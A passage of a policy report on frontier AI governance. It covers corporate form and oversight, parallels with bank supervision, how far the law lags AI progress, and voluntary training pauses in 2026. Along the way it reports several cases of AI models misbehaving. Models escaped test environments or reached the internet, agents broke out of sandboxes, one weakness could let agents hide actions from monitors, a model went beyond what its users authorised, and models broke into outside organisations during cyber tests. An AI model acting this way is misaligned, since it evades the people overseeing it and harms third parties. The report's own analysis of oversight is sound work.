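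Google DeepMind has the opposite problem. Alphabet can pay for almost any harm short of a catastrophe, and because Google built the laboratory into its main business, a plaintiff would not be left suing a subsidiary with no assets. But decisions are harder to trace, because several layers of management separate Demis Hassabis from the founders who control Alphabet. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under group-level activities, so readers of its accounts cannot tell how much Google DeepMind spends, let alone how much goes to safety. xAI's spending is similarly hard to identify within SpaceX, although it is clear who makes the decisions there.

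The table applies the four tests to each form. A company can appear in several rows. Anthropic, for example, is a listed PBC with a controlling group of founders and a trust.

| Form | Getting information | Answerable person | Ordering a change | Someone inside who may object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent (OpenAI) | Meetings and notices by agreement; subpoenas still necessary | Foundation directors, who owe duties to the mission | Attorney general can ask a court to enforce the mission | Safety committee, if it learns of the problem |
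| PBC status alone | A statement to stockholders every two years | Directors, but only to stockholders | Nothing beyond ordinary law | Directors may object without breaching their duty |
| Listed company | Regular reports on what matters to investors | Chief executive and finance chief, for the accuracy of the reports | SEC can act on disclosure, not on model safety | Independent audit committee |
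| Founder control | Depends on the other forms | The founder, beyond doubt | Very fast if he agrees | Staff, but no director who can overrule him |
| Unit of a conglomerate | Little about the unit itself | Unclear, because several layers share the decision | Parent can impose a change and pay for it | Parent's managers, who have other priorities |

In principle, the nonprofit parent is the easiest form to oversee, because officials can act on its mission. The form's first serious test is still under way, and so far OpenAI's nonprofit parent has not made the company noticeably more open than its rivals. A stock market listing produces the steadiest flow of information. A conglomerate is probably the hardest form for regulators to see into, though its size makes it the best able to pay.

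### How bank supervisors deal with ownership

Bank supervisors have decided for decades which owners and structures they can accept. In the United States, anyone who wants 25% of a bank's votes must notify a federal regulator, which can refuse a buyer who lacks the competence, integrity or money. In practice a 10% stake often triggers a review, and 10% is also the usual threshold in the European Union. American law also treats a company as controlling a bank if it can elect a majority of the bank's directors.

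These rules cover power as well as ownership of the profits. If similar ones applied to frontier developers, regulators would vet Zuckerberg, Founder LLC, the OpenAI Foundation and probably Anthropic's trust. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws require only the names of large owners, so founders whose power comes from their votes may not be disclosed.

Supervisors can also reject a company because of its structure. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and ran much of its business from London, so no single supervisor saw the whole bank. Regulators closed it in 1991 after discovering an enormous fraud. A 1995 European directive required supervisors to refuse a licence to any bank whose links with other companies would prevent effective supervision. In 2014 American regulators told eleven of the largest banks to simplify their legal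 structures so that they could fail without a public rescue. These cases are the best evidence that regulators consider some forms harder to oversee, although they objected to complexity, not to the presence or absence of a mission.

Owner approval has serious drawbacks for AI. Few people know enough to judge whether a founder is fit to control a frontier developer, and a government could use the power to reward its friends. Bank regulators have the same discretion, but they apply it to thousands of banks, so favouritism is easier to spot than it would be among five AI companies.

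After the financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which followed in 2016, regulators must approve each top manager of a bank before they start, and the bank must write down what each one is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager in charge of that area for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime applies to listed banks, member-owned building societies and British subsidiaries of foreign groups.

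TSB, then owned by the Spanish bank Sabadell, shows how this works inside a larger group. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built and run by another Sabadell company, and many people could not use their accounts for days. The regulators did not have to work out who in the group was to blame, because TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was formally responsible for that supplier. He paid an £81,620 fine, but not until 2023.

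The regime is weaker than its designers intended. Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the rule took effect. Fines have been rare. In the best-known case, Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and he kept his job until 2021. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two bodies that run the regime, nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer.

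### Tools that work under any form

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that if a bank regulator can name a responsible person in a mutual, a listed bank or a foreign subsidiary, an AI regulator could do the same for AI developers and perhaps ignore corporate form. They want each company to have a named person who can stop a model, and to publish the date when the arrangement began and a figure that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They would rather a company report that it has never stopped anything than describe its process. They add that people who challenge a decision should not depend on it for their pay or promotion.

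Other oversight tools, such as whistleblower complaints to the SEC, already apply across corporate forms. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, which was listed and founder-controlled, took thousands of internal documents to the SEC and argued that the company had misled investors about the harm its products did. In 2024 employees of OpenAI, a private company with a nonprofit parent, complained to the SEC that their contracts discouraged them from warning regulators.

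General enforcement powers also apply to companies of every form. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI and wrote to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI about chatbots that harm vulnerable users, as Lyn (2026) reports in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. A later letter from 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the testing that had led to the Hugging Face attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the states cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. Florida sued Sam Altman himself, along with five OpenAI companies (PPC Land (2026)), so it did not need OpenAI's structure to identify a person to hold accountable.

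These examples are good evidence that form matters less to a regulator with strong general tools. But Haugen's complaints led to no public penalty from the SEC, and the 15 states could only ask OpenAI to stop, because their letter was not an order. Bonta is asking a court to order the monitoring and secure test environments that a safety regulator might have required itself (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). A named officer also needs protection from the person who can dismiss him. At Meta that is Zuckerberg, so a law would have to provide some protection, as the FTC's order did for the privacy committee. At OpenAI the foundation could provide it without a new law.

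Nobody seems to have measured how companies of different forms respond to AI regulators. A useful study would compare how long each company took to report similar incidents, how much of a subpoena it answered and how soon it carried out an order. Evidence from elsewhere covers other questions, such as the lighter penalties for publicly owned utilities. American officials have investigated OpenAI far more than the other four developers, so any comparison would be unfair. The European Commission may be the first to collect suitable data, because its AI Office can put the same written questions to all five.

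## How long company decisions run ahead of the law

In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models, more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. For most of that time, companies made the decisions about the safety of their frontier models. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which lawyers call the pacing problem. Whoever controls a company makes more of these decisions the longer the law takes.

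### Why law lags, and when it does not

David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from unmade roads. The European Commission had similar trouble with the AI Act. Its 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators worked out most of those duties after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

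Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, set out the usual version of the pacing problem in 2011. He argued that many laws are written as if technology will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to respond.

Authorities can sometimes act quickly under existing law, however. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to block ChatGPT in March 2023, four months after its launch. OpenAI made changes and restored the service within about a month. California's attorney general also relied on existing law when he sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

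Legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that "lag" lumps together different problems. There may be no rule covering a new activity, or a rule may exist but be unclear in how it applies, cover too much or too little, or no longer have a purpose. SB 53's definition of a critical incident covers too little because it misses most break-ins by AI agents, and California could fix it by amending a few lines.

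Legislators can also write laws that adapt without new legislation. The Commission may change the AI Act's computing threshold, and New York's regulator can add reporting duties. The American framework laws also adapt, but mostly because companies may rewrite their own frameworks.

### The gap in months and in doublings

A delay of a year matters more if the technology changes quickly. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months, and that METR's November update found some capabilities still growing exponentially. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) in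 m months, or eightfold in a year.

The table uses this rate to measure the wait, in whole months, between signature and the first date an official can penalise a breach.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duties begin | Penalties possible | First compulsory audit | Wait after signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | No fixed date | 26 months: 6.5 doublings, tasks 90 times longer |
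| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | None | 3 months: 0.75 doublings, 1.7 times |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | None | 12 months: 3 doublings, 8 times |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025–26 session | July 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 2028 | 6 months: 1.5 doublings, 2.8 times; to the audits, 18 months: 4.5 doublings, 23 times |
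| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | February 2025 | September 2026 | January 2027 | No duty on developers | None | Not applicable |

The table makes SB 53 look quick because it leaves out the bill's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, which Senator Wiener introduced in February 2024. The first binding duty took effect 23 months after that, long enough for the tasks AI models can complete to become more than 50 times longer.

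Legislators can also postpone the dates in a statute. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Those duties do not cover the training of frontier models, but 16 months is long enough for four doublings on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to the federal proposal's three-year override of state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At that rate, three years is nine doublings, so AI would be able to complete tasks about 500 times longer when the states could act again.

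### How far to trust the measure

These multiples depend on the doubling time, not on how long a task AI can do today, which is much less certain. In a pseudonymous analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The estimated task lengths could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. If the doubling time were off by 10%, the tasks AI can do would be between 17 and 32 times longer by the time the Illinois audits arrive.

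However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models have now passed that easier range, so part of the past trend may overstate how fast they will improve.

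A more serious doubt is whether the benchmark describes real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimates that AI completes 80% of tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times higher. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, so at a constant growth rate the benchmark would be only 20 months ahead of real work. But Naam also finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

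OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to the faster estimate. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Even if it only doubled every seven months, it would grow about sixfold between the signing of the Illinois act and its first audits.

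AI also improves unevenly. Newsroom America reports that none of the evaluations AI models designed for METR were useful to its staff, though the newest models came closer than last year's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In the title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

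The benchmark may be less misleading for the dangers these laws address than for office work. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, and a computer can check whether an attempt to break into a network succeeded.

### Training and internal use

Even a law in full effect covers only part of what a developer does. None of the laws in the table requires permission to start training, and SB 53 requires only periodic summaries of the risks of internal use. The preamble to the EU Act exempts models that a company uses only for its internal processes, provided they are not essential to a service for outsiders and do not affect anyone's rights.

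Companies make extensive use of models they have not released. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises what they found. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, but was very unsure of that share. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

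Anthropic had estimated 1.7 times in a report on its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone do not clearly show any acceleration, so a regulator who looked only at released products would have missed it. If Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace, it will make as much progress in the 18 months before the first Illinois audits as it previously made in three years.

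No law gave METR this access, and Anthropic kept control over what the public could learn from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic also wrote, and can revise, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed that threshold, according to thezvi.

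### What companies held back in 2026

Companies can also be more careful than the law requires. Between August and November 2026, three developers held back work they could legally have continued.

| Company | What it held back | Length | Fraction of a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release, August | Two weeks | 0.1 |
| OpenAI | Training and other tool-using work on its most capable models, September | 11 days | 0.1 |
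| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October | About two months, until GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.5 |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training, August | Several weeks | About 0.25 |
| Meta | A Muse model, by mid-September | Unclear | Unclear |

All the delays of known length were shorter than one doubling and much shorter than the gaps in the law. Research on other projects continued during some of them.

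OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment. By OpenAI's own count, documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September and grew fastest after the Hugging Face attack.

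The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September, several days before the public heard about it. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found ways to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before resuming.

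OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to resume training, and outsiders had only a limited part in the process. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

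OpenAI gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the product was nearly finished. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the decision to safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised, so OpenAI was in almost the same situation as the imaginary developer whose model fails a test. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by late November. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges it "pretty misaligned" and prone to going beyond what users asked for. This is one reviewer's opinion, but if he is right, the delay did not fully fix the problem that caused it.

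### Calls for a slower pace

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for outside evaluators to work permanently inside the laboratories, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. He committed Anthropic only to the first of these, which it could do alone. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Hassabis approved of the direction but left the details open, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Three days later, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down and said Meta had already delayed a model on its own.

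Amodei also admitted that democracies can slow down only so much if they want to keep their lead over China. Spending commitments make slowing down harder still. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, more than five times what its share sale later raised. A company with such commitments needs revenue from new models to pay for them.

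On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying the company would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is stronger than Anthropic's current safety policy, which no longer commits it to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Investors could in theory sue over a public promise that he knew to be false when he made it, but a claim as vague as "confidence" would be very hard to disprove.

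To agree on a common pace, companies would need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the right next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published its internal figures, which helps its competitors, and Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

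thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but notes that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score nearly the same. A limit set in 2023 on this measure alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, so a voluntary limit can go out of date as easily as a statutory one.

### Who decided, and why

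Managers probably made all these decisions, with Zuckerberg having the last word at Meta. The OpenAI foundation's safety committee could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no public sign that it did.

Corporate form does not explain these choices well. A company with a nonprofit parent, one with a mission trust and one with a controlling founder all held something back. Only the two PBCs are known to have paused training, which might suggest that form matters, but they had also suffered the worst known incidents, and those fit the timing better. OpenAI's first pause came a month after the Hugging Face attack, and its second came within days of an escape. Anthropic stopped its outside cyber evaluations after its models broke into other organisations during such tests.

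In November, Paul Christiano, the foundation director who observes OpenAI's commercial board, predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until security and alignment had improved (reported by thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The nonprofit parent gave a critic a view of the company's decisions, but one director cannot stop a release, and the rest of the board apparently did not try to stop this one.

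Pending law alone is a weak explanation for these steps. SB 53 was already in force and did not require any of them, and Florida asked a court to halt OpenAI's work only after the second pause had begun. Ordinary liability may have mattered more, because a company that carries on after an agent has escaped gives future plaintiffs strong evidence of carelessness, and state officials were already asking questions.

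Reputation probably mattered too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, OpenAI hoped to list, and both wanted legislators and customers to trust them. Concern for reputation can make a company cautious, but it is less reliable when the public does not know about a problem. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 is the best counterexample, because the company found the fault in its own tests and could have kept quiet.

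### When internal governance would matter less

The law would first have to cover decisions made before release to become the main constraint. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which covers AI that helps to build new models, would partly do this. OpenAI itself says that laboratories should have to report signs of such self-improvement, but reporting would leave the decision with the company. For a limit to be binding, someone other than the company would have to set it, or a regulator would have to approve any loosening of the company's own limit.

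The regulator would also have to work as fast as the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that every developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a rival will launch in three weeks, an inspector who needs three months cannot affect the decision. Anthropic's draft bill set an unusually short deadline of 72 hours for reporting an imminent danger. Checking also requires an agreed standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure.

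For a rule to constrain a company, breaking it would have to cost more than obeying it. The American fines are far too small for that, but the EU's could be large enough, at least for a company the size of Alphabet. The rule would also have to bind competitors, because otherwise competitive pressure would lead companies to lobby to loosen it. No American law can bind a Chinese developer that stays out of the American market.

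The EU comes closest to meeting these conditions, though its powers are only four months old and mostly concern models on the European market. In the United States, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Congress may move faster after the next serious incident. Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties have formed a caucus to help write AI bills and respond quickly when systems malfunction.

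This delay matters more if AI advances quickly. thezvi puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If it does, the people who control the developers will have made the most important decisions before any audits begin in Illinois. If Naam is right that AI improves slowly at real work, legislators have time to pass several more laws and correct them.
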